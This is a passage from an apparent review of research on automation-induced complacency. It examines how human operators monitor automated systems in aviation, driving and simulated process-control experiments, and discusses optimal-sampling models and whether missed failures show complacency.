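Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where their controllers were looking. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

This is direct evidence that complacency involves looking less, but some of the looking may result from detecting a conflict, because a controller who notices something odd looks again to make sure. To rule this out, a researcher would have to count only the looks made before the controller became suspicious, and it is hard to know when that was.

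Looking elsewhere does not seem to be the only reason operators miss failures. In the earlier experiments, the gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks. Singh (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, put them in the center, but people still monitored them poorly when the program's reliability was constant and better when it varied.

Duley and colleagues (1997) went further and placed the gauges on top of the tracking task, so people had the gauges in view whenever they followed the target. The effect remained, which means that people were not missing failures simply by turning away. They may still not have looked directly at the gauges, though, and the overlaid display was cluttered.

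Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found something similar in a more realistic setting, a Boeing 747-400 simulator, where they recorded the eye movements of 20 airline pilots. The pilots often did not check that the autopilot had entered the mode they had selected. In other cases they looked at the mode display but did not think about it enough to understand what the aircraft would do. People supervising a simulated space station have likewise followed a wrong diagnosis after opening the readings that contradicted it.

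Attention can leave an automated task in at least two ways. An operator can look at the task less often, or look as often as before but take in less. A count of looks measures only the first change, so it can overstate how well the operator is monitoring.

### The 2010 model

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model of how an operator comes to monitor less over time. It begins with the operator's complacency potential, or tendency to monitor too little. In the model, the operator's personality and attitude to technology affect this tendency, as do the automation's reliability and consistency, so it is not a fixed trait.

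The tendency affects behavior when circumstances allow it. An operator with several tasks has to choose which to attend to, usually without thinking about it, and tiredness and motivation also affect the choice. He then gives the automated task less attention than it needs, either by looking at it less or by thinking less about what he sees.

While the automation works, the loss of attention has no visible effect. If the automation fails, the operator does not know enough about the situation to notice. Parasuraman and Manzey meant the sequence to cover automation bias as well as complacency, so it can end in either an omission error or a commission error.

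The model also has two feedback loops. In one, the operator pays less attention, nothing bad happens, and he becomes more inclined to do the same again. Parasuraman and Manzey compared this to learned carelessness, in which people drop a precaution after skipping it several times without harm. In the other, the automation fails, and the operator relies on it less and monitors it more closely.

The two loops do not run equally often. The pilot whose altitude device fails once in about 250 flights learns on all the other flights that he could have skipped the checks. One failure would have to change his behavior a great deal to offset those flights, and Parasuraman and Manzey did not specify how much monitoring a failure restores or how quickly the effect wears off.

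Some evidence for the loop that lowers monitoring comes from ordinary roads. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) followed up an earlier four-week trial of a Volvo that could keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. In the second part of that trial, drivers were more likely to take their eyes and hands away from driving when using the system than when driving manually. The change fits the model, but drivers who have learned how the system works might also know better when they can safely look away.

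The 1992 results give less support to the loop in which noticing failures restores monitoring. People using automation with constant low reliability had seven failures every ten minutes, but they did no better at detecting them than people who had two. One possible reason is that they missed most of the failures and learned nothing from them, because a missed gauge returned to normal after ten seconds with no penalty or message. But if both groups caught a third of their failures, the low-reliability group still noticed more than two every ten minutes, while the other group noticed less than one. That difference should have made the low-reliability group more vigilant, but apparently it did not.

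The last 20 minutes of the experiment fit the model better, because the same people did catch more once the program stopped working altogether. Perhaps a person comes to expect a steady number of failures, and only a change prompts him to pay more attention. That would explain why variable reliability helped so much. It would also mean that the model needs to distinguish failures that surprise the operator from those he has come to expect.

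### Whether trust drives the change

Many accounts of complacency add trust to this sequence. When the automation works, the operator trusts it more and therefore watches it less. The first step has reasonable support. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, put drivers in a simulated automated car that began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. Each driver experienced this four times, twice with an on-screen warning and twice without. The 50 drivers whose sessions produced usable data trusted automated driving less after the experiment than before it. Whether a warning appeared affected their trust in the car more than the amount of traffic did.

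These questionnaire results concern how failures affect trust, and they do not establish that drivers who trusted the car less watched it more closely. The study by Bailey and Scerbo mentioned earlier did find that people who trusted a system more monitored it worse, but poor monitoring may itself raise trust, because someone who rarely checks a machine sees few of its mistakes and has less reason to distrust it. Ye, Liu and Butz (2025) allow for this possibility in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* when they describe reliability as impairing people's monitoring, which then affects their trust.

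Trust also doesn't explain why complacency disappeared in the 1993 experiment when people had only one task. The program was just as reliable, so they had the same grounds for trusting it. Competition from other work explains the difference more simply. Trust may still influence which task a busy operator drops. To test this, an experimenter would have to change people's trust without changing the automation or the workload, perhaps by telling two groups different things about the same device.

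### Whether attention shrinks

In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton proposed instead that automation harms performance by giving people too little to do. Most theories of attention treat it as a limited resource. In the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 1973 theory, a person has a single pool of attention and performs badly when their tasks together demand more than it contains. Later theories divided the pool, so a visual task and a spoken one interfere with each other less than two visual tasks do.

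On either theory, automating a task should leave a person with more attention to spare. Young and Stanton argued that the pool of attention itself shrinks when there is less work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that driving takes 60 of a driver's 100 units of attention, and automation reduces this to 20. If the pool stays the same size, he has 80 units left for an emergency. If it shrinks to 40, he has only 20 left and can't handle an emergency that needs 30. He could have handled it while driving by hand, when he had 40 units left. On their account, a driver could respond badly even if he was looking at the road and had nothing else on his mind.

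If complacency comes from competition between tasks, people should monitor worst when they are busy, but if it comes from a shrunken capacity for attention, they should monitor worst when they have almost nothing to do. In the 1993 experiments, people missed most of the failures when they had three tasks and very few when they had one. This result favors competition, and a shrunken capacity cannot explain it.

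It might explain problems that develop over longer and quieter periods than the half-hour sessions in 1993. It could also explain some cases of looking without noticing, because a person with less attention would take in less from each look. But the people in Duley's experiment were busy with manual tasks, so they at least did not have too little work.

Automation does not always reduce the mental effort of driving. The AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* describes experiments with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching. To measure workload, the experiments had drivers respond to a separate signal, since people respond more slowly when they have more on their minds. Workload was higher with the automation than without it. Supervising a car properly may be harder than driving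 it. However, people in an experiment probably supervise more conscientiously than they would on their way to work, so the result does not rule out underload on a familiar road.

### Failures without a warning

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers studied silent failures, in which automation stops working properly without warning. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better*, tested drivers whose automated car could no longer operate but did not detect this. Those with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off it. Every hands-on driver acted before the car drifted out of its lane.

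Reaching for a steering wheel takes about a second, so it cannot account for a difference of nearly five seconds. Drivers holding the wheel may have been more involved in the driving and therefore monitored it better, or they may have felt through their hands that the car had stopped steering. The distinction matters for complacency because drivers can feel that change without watching at all.

Drivers may not know that their monitoring has become worse. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a simulator study by George Nasser and Ben Morrison at Macquarie University. People using automated driving recognized hazards more slowly than people driving manually, and they overestimated their awareness of the situation and their readiness to respond. Drivers who overestimate themselves this way have no reason to correct their behavior until something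 goes wrong.

A gradual decline in an automated system's reliability poses another problem, because a few mistakes are normal and no single one proves that anything has changed. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how large a decline has to be before people report it. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. They first learned the aid's reliability, which was either 75 or 90 percent. They then checked its judgments on 100 more screens and pressed a button if they thought it had become worse. Its reliability either stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points.

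Tan and colleagues defined the detection threshold as the fall in reliability at which half of people would have reported a decline. After 100 screens, the threshold was 2.5 points for an aid that started at 75 percent reliability and 4.6 points for one that started at 90 percent, so the better aid had to deteriorate more before people reported it. After 20 screens, the thresholds were much higher, at 18 and 16 points respectively, but these are extrapolations because the largest fall in the experiment was ten points.

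The rest of the results complicate the apparent link between complacency and the higher threshold for the better aid. Tan and colleagues' fitted model gives the following chances that a typical participant had reported a decline by the end of the 100 screens.

| Actual fall in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

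People with the less reliable aid often reported a decline that had not happened, so their lower threshold came partly from a greater readiness to report one. People with the better aid needed more evidence, but they made far fewer false reports and detected the largest decline at least as often. That decline was also easier to see with the better aid, because it doubled the error rate from 10 to 20 percent, while the other aid's rose only from 25 to 35 percent.

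Participants also had to check every screen, so they had little opportunity to look away from the task. They could see each mistake but still had to decide whether it was bad luck or a sign that the aid had become less reliable. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time makes about ten mistakes in 100 screens, and chance commonly moves that number up or down by three. If its reliability falls to 85 percent, it will make about 15 mistakes, which an attentive person could reasonably attribute to bad luck.

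## How much monitoring detection requires

Whether an operator monitors too little depends on the standard, and researchers have used at least three. An operator can meet one and fall short of another, so anyone who calls an operator complacent has to say which standard they are using.

### Three standards

The simplest standard is that operators should detect problems as well with automation as they would under manual control. Metzger and Parasuraman applied it when they compared how often air traffic controllers caught a conflict with and without an aid. The standard needs no theory, because the experimenter only has to measure manual performance. But people may also do badly without the machine. If they catch six problems in ten, an operator using the machine can meet the standard and still miss four, which may be far too many.

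The required monitoring rate is the lowest rate at which the operator catches a failure in time with a stated probability, say 95 percent. It depends on how long the operator has before the failure does harm and how much he takes in at each look, but not on how often the automation fails. An autopilot that fails once in ten years needs checking as often as one that fails every week, because the pilot has the same amount of time to catch either failure before the aircraft hits the ground.

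The optimal monitoring rate minimizes the total expected loss from missed failures and from time taken away from other tasks. Unlike the rate required for detection, it depends heavily on how often the automation fails.

### Reading a moving gauge

Early attempts to calculate how often a person should check an instrument used the sampling theorem from communications engineering. According to the theorem, if a signal contains no frequency above W cycles a second, 2W readings a second are enough to reconstruct it completely. If a pointer's fastest movement is one full swing every ten seconds, W is 0.1 and the observer needs a reading every five seconds. Someone who looked only every ten seconds might see the pointer at the same place in each swing and conclude that it was not moving.

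In the 1950s the psychologist John Senders proposed that people watching several instruments look at each one about as often as the sampling theorem requires. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966), Senders, Elkind and colleagues described a test of this idea they ran in 1964. Five high school students each watched six electrical meters whose pointers moved unpredictably. The highest frequency in a pointer's movement ranged from 0.03 cycles a second on the slowest meter to 0.48 on the fastest. The students pressed a silent switch whenever a pointer went above +40 or below −40 on a scale from −50 to +50. After the students had practiced for about ten hours, the experimenters filmed where they looked.

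The six frequencies added up to 1.2 cycles a second, so the theorem required 2.4 looks a second in total. A look at an instrument takes about 0.4 seconds on average, including the move from one dial to the next, which allows about 2.5 looks a second. The experimenters had chosen the signals to keep the students almost fully occupied.

One student's fastest meter was accidentally not working, which left the student some time to spare. The theorem required about 0.06 looks per second at the slowest meter, but the student looked at it 0.35 times per second. The student looked at the fastest working meter 0.56 times per second, less than twice as often, although its signal was more than ten times as fast. The student spread the spare looks roughly evenly over the five working meters. This evidence comes from only one student, but people in the single-task experiment of 1993 also monitored well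 when they had time to spare.

Senders's main finding was that how often people looked at a dial increased linearly with the dial's frequency, according to *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018). *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* reports that a replication with modern eye-tracking equipment confirmed his findings.

People can follow this pattern without reconstructing the whole signal, as the theorem assumes they do. Senders and colleagues acknowledged that most observers are "check-reading", which means looking only to see whether a value is within its limits. The students were doing this too. In Senders's earlier experiment, looks were proportional to frequency because all the signals varied by the same amount and had the same limits. With unequal limits, a fast pointer that never came near its limit would have needed very little attention.

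An observer checking a limit should also take account of the last reading, and Senders and colleagues included a derivation by Elkind that shows how. Let Y be the last reading, σ the standard deviation of the signal around an average of zero, and ρ the correlation between the signal now and at some later time. The best prediction of the later reading is ρY, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²). As time passes, ρ falls and the prediction becomes less certain. The observer should look again when the chance that the signal is over the limit reaches the highest level he will accept.

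Suppose σ is 10, the limit is 20, and ρ falls to 37 percent after one minute and keeps falling at the same proportional rate. An observer who accepts a one percent chance of being over the limit can wait about 40 seconds after a reading of 0, eight seconds after a reading of 10, and less than two seconds after a reading of 15.

Neither rule works well for automation that may fail, because both depend on the signal continuing to behave as it has. While an autopilot works, the altimeter barely moves. Its highest frequency is close to zero, so by the sampling theorem the pilot would need to look at it very rarely. Elkind's rule would also allow a long wait, since the reading is steady and far from any limit. If the autopilot then disengages, the altimeter behaves differently, and its earlier readings could not have shown how soon the pilot needed to look. To set a monitoring rate, the pilot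 has to know how fast the aircraft gets into trouble after a failure.

### What a look costs

Senders and colleagues noted that an observer incurs some loss with each look and some loss when a reading goes out of limits. Together these losses determine how likely trouble must be before a look is worthwhile. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970), Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, worked out a procedure for finding the best interval between looks for a supervisor who resets the controls after each look, using the best information available.

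Before looking, the supervisor can list the possible readings, estimate the probability of each, and work out how much knowing each one would improve his control settings. The average improvement, weighted by probability, is the value of looking. Immediately after a look, another has almost no value, because little can have changed. The value grows as the old reading goes out of date, and the best interval balances this growth against the time and effort looking takes. Two instruments that move in exactly the same way may therefore need different amounts of attention if mistakes are more serious on one of them.

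People depart from such optimal strategies in consistent ways. In an experiment by Sheridan and Rouse, people predicted the output of a randomly driven system at their own pace. They tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when the optimal strategy called for them. This looks more like excessive caution than complacency, although predicting a signal that always moves is unlike supervising a machine that seldom fails. Sheridan and Rouse also calculated which system characteristics would have made each person's behavior closest to optimal. Similarly, an operator might choose a monitoring rate that suits his estimate of how often the automation fails, but that estimate might be wrong.

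The SEEV model, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues, predicts how people divide their looks among several displays. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. People look more at a display if it catches the eye (salience), if they expect to find something new there often (expectancy), and if it serves an important task (value). They look less at a display that takes more work to turn to (effort).

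Only expectancy and value give an operator a good reason to look at something. Researchers can therefore drop salience and effort from the model and use the rest as a benchmark for how operators should divide their attention. Pilots may fall short of that benchmark when they monitor an autopilot's mode display, which matters a great deal but may consist of a few small letters that they have to look away from the window to read. The benchmark concerns only shares of attention, so it cannot establish whether the autopilot's share is enough to catch a failure in time.

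### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an automated system fails without warning, and the operator must look at it within T = 1 minute to prevent harm. If he looks at random moments, r times a minute on average, his chance of missing the failure is exp(−rT). He misses 37 percent of failures at an average of one look a minute and 14 percent at two, and he needs three to catch 95 percent.

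If half of an operator's looks fail to register, he needs six a minute. If every look registers but he needs two readings to be sure something is changing, he needs about 4.7 a minute. Regular looks are more efficient, because an operator who looked exactly once a minute would always look in time. Few people with other work can keep to such a schedule. They are more likely to look in bursts, with long gaps while they attend to something else, and then even an average of three looks a minute may be too few.

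The required rate may also be more than one person can manage. At one second per look, three looks a minute take up 5 percent of the operator's time. Supervising 20 such systems would take all his time, and with 30 he would fall below the required rate on some of them however hard he tried.

The cost-optimal rate minimizes the total cost per minute, cr + fL exp(−rT), where f is the number of failures per minute, L is the loss from each missed failure and c is the cost of each look. This rate is ln(fLT/c)/T, or zero if fLT is less than c. The table compares it with the required rate of three looks a minute, using L = 10,000 and c = 0.05 in any currency.

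| Automation fails once in | Looks a minute | Failures missed | Cost of looking per hour | Expected loss from misses per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5.8 (cost-optimal) | 0.3% | 17.4 | 3 | 20.4 |
| 10 hours | 3 (required) | 5% | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| 1,000 hours | 1.2 (cost-optimal) | 30% | 3.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 hours | 3 (required) | 5% | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

When the automation fails once in 1,000 hours, the cost-optimal operator checks it less than half as often as he would need to to catch 95 percent of failures, and he misses nearly a third of them. An investigator examining one of those misses would find that the operator had checked too seldom to catch the failure reliably, even though checking more often would have cost more than it saved. When failures are common, he should check more often than the 95 percent target requires, because missing even 5 percent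 of them is expensive.

The expected loss from misses is 3 an hour at both cost-optimal rates, because the loss at the optimum equals c/T whatever the failure rate. In both cases the operator misses one failure about every 3,333 hours. Making the automation 100 times more reliable lets him look much less often but doesn't reduce the number of failures he misses. If the automation fails less than once in 3,333 hours, he should not look at all.

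These results depend heavily on the loss from a miss. With one failure in 1,000 hours, the loss-minimizing rate reaches three looks a minute if the loss from a miss is 60,000. If the loss is 100 million, as it might be in a crash, the rate is 10.4 looks a minute. It would fall below three only if the automation failed less than once in about 1.7 million hours. So the two standards conflict when a missed failure causes a fairly small loss or the automation is extraordinarily reliable.

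The cost-optimal rate of looking also depends on how reliably each look registers. If half of the looks fail to register, the rate for automation that fails every 10 hours rises from 5.8 to 10.2 looks a minute. For automation that fails every 1,000 hours, it falls from 1.2 to 1.0, because each look is now too ineffective to justify looking more often. At that rate, the operator misses 60 percent of failures. When failures are rare, an operator could therefore have good reason to look less often at a display that is hard to read.

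A mistaken belief about reliability can cause much larger losses. Suppose the operator thinks the automation fails once every 1,000 hours when it fails once every 10. He looks 1.2 times a minute, which would be optimal if he were right, but the expected loss from missed failures is 300 an hour instead of 3.

### A model of the flight simulation

Calculating an optimum for a real task is harder because it requires measuring how performance depends on how often people look. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated one for Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 flight simulation, which combined a tracking task, a fuel task, and a gauge-monitoring task automated by a program. They assumed that each look lasts one second, so looks at the three tasks cannot total more than one per second.

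Bagheri and Jamieson gave each task an error score between zero and one. For the gauges, this was the share of the program's failures that the operator missed. For tracking, it was the share of time the aircraft spent outside its target area, and for fuel, the share of time the tanks were outside their limits. In a pilot study, the researchers measured people's performance as they looked at one task at a fixed rate, timed by a metronome. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of results and searched for the way to divide looks among the tasks that minimized the sum of the three scores.

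When the program caught 87.5 percent of malfunctions, the best strategy was to give 23.2 percent of looks to the gauges, 65.1 percent to tracking and 11.7 percent to fuel. When it caught 56.25 percent, the figures were 22.8, 65.4 and 11.8 percent. In both cases, the best strategy meant looking at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

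The optimum hardly changes with reliability because the model uses the share of failures missed rather than the number. Missing half of the failures counts as 0.5 with either program, although in ten minutes that means missing one of two with the more reliable program and, on average, 3.5 of seven with the less reliable one. The failures were also unpredictable and stayed visible for ten seconds with either program, so the same rate of looking caught the same share. Looking at the gauges carried no penalty of its own and only took time from the other two tasks, whose difficulty did not depend on the program's reliability.

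The optimum changes if each missed failure and each look carry fixed penalties. Under the assumptions of the invented example, but with ten seconds to catch a failure, an operator facing seven failures should look about 7.5 more times a minute than one facing two. This difference is the same whatever the sizes of the two penalties, as long as both operators should look at all. For comparison, one look every 4.3 seconds is 14 a minute. Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum therefore accounts for competing work but, like the required rate, does not account for how often failures occur.

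Counting shares was reasonable for Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, because they told people the three tasks were equally important. The 1993 experimenters had told people to focus on the manual tasks, so this optimum would be too demanding a standard for those operators. Nobody in the later experiment could have followed it exactly either, because it assumes people never look away from the screen, and they had to look at the keyboard to work the controls. Bagheri and Jamieson offered it as a reference point for comparing strategies, not as a target. They also based the fuel curve on only three people, whose results varied widely.

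At the optimal rates, an operator could do nearly perfectly on all three tasks. He would also catch almost all the malfunctions without a program monitoring the gauges, which led Bagheri and Jamieson to question whether that task needed automating. If he has to look at the gauges as much as he would when doing the task manually, the program saves him only the key presses. It can save him more work only if he can safely look less.

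### Monitoring that improved with time

Bagheri and Jamieson then used the model to analyze eye movements from their own repeat of the 1993 experiment, in which twenty-four people, in four groups of six, worked through twelve ten-minute blocks. Operators whose program stayed at the higher reliability looked at the gauges less than the other groups did, and significantly less efficiently than the optimum. Operators whose program varied in reliability did not differ significantly from the optimum on the gauges. The groups did not differ significantly in how efficiently they looked at the other two tasks, although people in every group tended to look at the fuel task more than was optimal and at the tracking task less.

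The group with constant high reliability became less efficient at monitoring over the first three blocks. The rate at which its operators looked at the gauges moved further from the optimum, so the model predicted more missed failures. Their monitoring then began to improve, and by the eighth block it was comparable to the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this trend counted against complacency, which is supposed to develop as people spend longer with reliable automation.

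That conclusion depends on treating complacency as something that grows. If complacency means monitoring below a standard, these operators were complacent by the model's standard in the early blocks and became less so. The change over time is also uncertain, because the effect of block on the overall cost of people's strategies was not statistically significant across all four groups (p = .09), and the trend for the gauges in this group comes from only six people.

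The improvement began in the fourth block, at the start of the second 30-minute session. At the end of each session, the experimenters asked people how much they trusted the program and how confident they were in their own performance. The questions, the break between sessions, or both may have prompted people to watch the gauges more carefully. The group with constant high reliability also had the least confidence in its ability to catch failures, although this difference was not quite significant. These operators knew the program sometimes failed but rarely saw it fail, so they may have suspected they were missing failures.

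Bagheri and Jamieson also suggested that this group looked less because catching a failure rewards an operator for looking, and people with the better program had fewer failures to catch. An operator who looks every 4.3 seconds makes about 70 looks per failure if there are two failures in ten minutes, and about 20 if there are seven. The model treats these two operators alike, but an operator who minds the effort of looking has a reason to look less when failures are rare.

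This group's looking improved, but its detection rate stayed significantly below that of the others. The operators may have made some of the extra looks without noticing what was there, as people did in other experiments. Detection is also a coarse measure here, because the six operators had only 12 failures between them in each block, so a single detection changed the group's rate by about eight percentage points.

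## Whether missed failures show complacency, and whether the word explains them

Bagheri and Jamieson's search for an optimum took up an objection that the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki had raised in 2000. Experimenters had been inferring complacency from missed failures. Moray and Inagaki argued that nobody could do this without first working out how many failures a good operator would miss. Their argument, which Moray developed further in 2003, runs as follows:

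1. A person can attend to only a little at a time, so every look at one display takes time from the others.
2. An operator should therefore check each display as often as the chance and the cost of missing something there justify.
3. Highly reliable automation seldom goes wrong, so it deserves few looks.
4. An operator who gives it only those few looks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails.

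An operator can monitor exactly as he should and still miss a failure, so a miss alone does not prove complacency. Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki as saying that poor system design may be at fault instead.

Moray distinguished complacent operators, who check less often than is optimal, from skeptical ones, who check more often, and eutactic ones, who check at the optimal rate. Suppose a pilot on some flight should ideally check the altimeter every 30 seconds. A pilot who checks it every two minutes is complacent, and one who checks it every five seconds is skeptical. The skeptical pilot will catch the most autopilot failures but may miss radio calls. An experimenter who counted only missed autopilot failures would rank the skeptical pilot best, and could easily mistake the eutactic pilot for a complacent one.

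The weakest step in the argument is the claim that reliable automation needs few checks. When a miss could destroy an aircraft, even a very small chance of failure justifies frequent checks, as the calculation with invented numbers showed. The argument also doesn't specify whose effort and losses count. A pilot makes all the effort of checking the altimeter but shares the loss from a crash with his passengers, so the rate of checking that suits him may be too low for them.

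A miss can still be evidence of complacency without proving it. Suppose half the operators in a control room are eutactic and miss 30 percent of failures, while the other half are complacent and miss 80 percent. One miss raises the probability that an operator is complacent from 50 to 73 percent, and three in a row raise it to 95 percent. An accident investigator usually has only one miss, while the experimenters in 1993 had many from each person. But the calculation requires knowing how often a eutactic operator would miss, and the 1993 experimenters had not worked that out.

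### Checking a diagnosis on a simulated space station

Dietrich Manzey and his co-workers in Berlin responded by recording what people checked as well as what they missed. In their experiments, engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept the air in a spacecraft cabin within limits. When a part failed, for example when a valve leaked, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the fault. The student then ordered a repair, which took a minute. If he ordered the wrong repair, he had to keep controlling the system by hand until he found the real fault and had it repaired.

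A student could check the aid's diagnosis by opening tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each stayed hidden until he clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer recorded every reading he opened. He also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

The researchers decided in advance which readings were relevant to each diagnosis, and scored each student by the share of those readings he opened before ordering a repair. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, described a score of zero as extreme complacency and a score of one as "no complacency at all". *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), reported two larger experiments of the same kind. In all three experiments, the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis.

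| Experiment | Readings opened while the aid was right | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, students who had opened everything they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with or without missed faults (23 students) | 60% | 74% | About 20% |
| Three kinds of aid (42 students) | 93.5% | 43% | 61% |
| With or without an early wrong diagnosis (88 students) | 97% with, 92% without | 12.5% | 45% |

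In another experiment, by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, 21 percent followed a wrong diagnosis. The rates vary so much that we can't use any of them to estimate how often operators in general would make this mistake. Some of the gap between 60 and 93.5 percent may also come from the scoring, because the higher figure counts only the readings a student strictly needed, while the lower one counts all those the researchers considered relevant.

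In the experiment with three kinds of aid, another 14 students worked without one. Thirteen of them correctly diagnosed the critical fault, which the aids got wrong, compared with 24 of the 42 students who had an aid. So the aids made students worse at diagnosing that fault, and this finding does not depend on how anyone defines adequate checking. Results were similar whether the aid only named the fault, also listed what to do, or carried out the repair once the student agreed.

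### Whether the students were being sensible

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) took findings like these as an answer to Moray and Inagaki. They argued that a rational strategy could not explain people's behavior, because people had checked less than a normative standard required. But that standard was full verification, which ignores the time and attention each check takes. Moray's optimum accounts for both, so a eutactic operator, who checks at the optimal rate, could score well below one against the full-verification standard.

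Counting the time a check takes and the harm a wrong diagnosis does can reverse the verdict. Suppose a check takes 12 seconds and following a wrong diagnosis wastes 90, with a minute spent on a useless repair and 30 seconds on finding the real fault. Checking then saves time on average only if the aid is wrong more than once in 7.5 diagnoses. In the experiment with three kinds of aid, it was wrong once in 19. Judged by time alone, students should not have checked at all, and those who opened nearly every necessary reading were skeptical. If the cabin had held a real crew, a wrong diagnosis might have killed someone, and students who left even a few necessary readings unopened would have been complacent.

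Relying on the aid did not hurt their overall results either. On the 18 faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, students with the aid were almost always right, while students without it were right about 91 percent of the time. Over all 19 faults, this comes to about 0.4 mistakes per student with the aid and 1.7 without. A student who accepted every diagnosis unchecked would have made one mistake.

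The students had instructions to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, and an operator may owe his employer a check even if he does not think it worthwhile. Failing to follow the instructions is a reason to call him careless about his duties, but it does not mean he checked less than was optimal.

Several details suggest that students were weighing whether checking was worth the effort. As they gained experience, they stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, and kept opening the necessary ones at the same rate. Manzey and colleagues call this "optimization of information sampling". Students also skipped more of the necessary steps when checking took more work. They completed 97.6 percent of them when a diagnosis required only two readings, 93.1 percent when it required three or four, and 91.1 percent when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what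 happened. Students whose aid carried out repairs were the most likely to skip the interventions.

Other details are harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort. Of the 18 students in that experiment who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had already opened every reading they needed to reject it, which students trying to save effort would not have done.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students looked at the readings without taking them in. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted it spent the same time as before. But the extra time may be a result of noticing the contradiction rather than the reason they noticed it, since people stop to think when they see an unexpected number. Some students may also have opened the readings because the experimenters expected it and saved themselves the effort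 of thinking about them, which would be sensible in an experiment but would not protect a crew.

Bahner and colleagues found another pattern that a single optimal level of checking cannot explain. Before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the students who later rejected it had opened an average of 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. They all had the same task and had seen the aid give the same diagnoses. Unless some of them minded checking much more than others, they cannot all have been near the optimum, so some must have been complacent or some skeptical, but the scores do not show which.

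### What failures in training changed

Bahner and colleagues warned all their students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also failed to report two of the ten faults that occurred in training. These students later opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with about 14 for those who had received only the warning. When the aid then missed a fault, 18 percent of the students who had experienced misses in training overlooked it, compared with 80 percent of the others. At the next miss the rates were similar, at 18 and 22 percent, presumably because both groups had by then experienced the aid's misses.

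The same training had no effect on how students treated diagnoses. Both groups checked them about equally and were about equally likely to follow the wrong one. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. In an exploratory analysis, however, those students did not check more while the aid was silent.

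These differences give little support to Parasuraman and Manzey's answer to Moray, because a eutactic operator would also check more after seeing failures. One common way to estimate a probability from a few cases is to add one success and one failure to the record. With ten faults in training, this gives an expected miss rate of 8 percent for a student who has seen no misses and 25 percent for one who has seen two. The students were warned that the aid might fail, but were not told how often. Both groups could have been checking sensibly, given what they had seen.

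Manzey and colleagues gave 44 of the 88 students in the experiment a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these students followed another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. Students were not more likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Among those without an early failure, six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 after 20. The difference could be chance, but it does not support the idea that people grow more complacent the longer a machine works well. However, the longest sessions lasted only two hours, and a pilot may use the same autopilot for years.

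The experiments show that people often check incompletely, that an aid can make them worse at spotting its errors, and that some people open the right readings but learn nothing from them. They do not show that people checked less than was worthwhile. To test that, the experimenters would have had to set how much a wrong repair and each check would count against the students, and tell them.

### Complacency as a folk model

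Moray and Inagaki wanted better evidence of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected more fundamentally that the concept was not scientific. They used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation of behavior that researchers adopt without testing it. They criticized such models on three grounds.

One objection to explaining missed failures by complacency is that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. An investigator who attributes a missed failure to complacency, and complacency to overconfidence, has explained neither complacency nor overconfidence. The human factors consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, reports Dekker and Hollnagel's view that complacency should not count as an objective cause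 of anything, and that component behaviors such as diverted attention or gathering too little information explain more.

The charge is fair against definitions that equate complacency with contentment or a low index of suspicion, but less fair against the space-station experiments, which broke the behavior into parts. In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of these remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. One knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only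 four could not recall everything they had checked.

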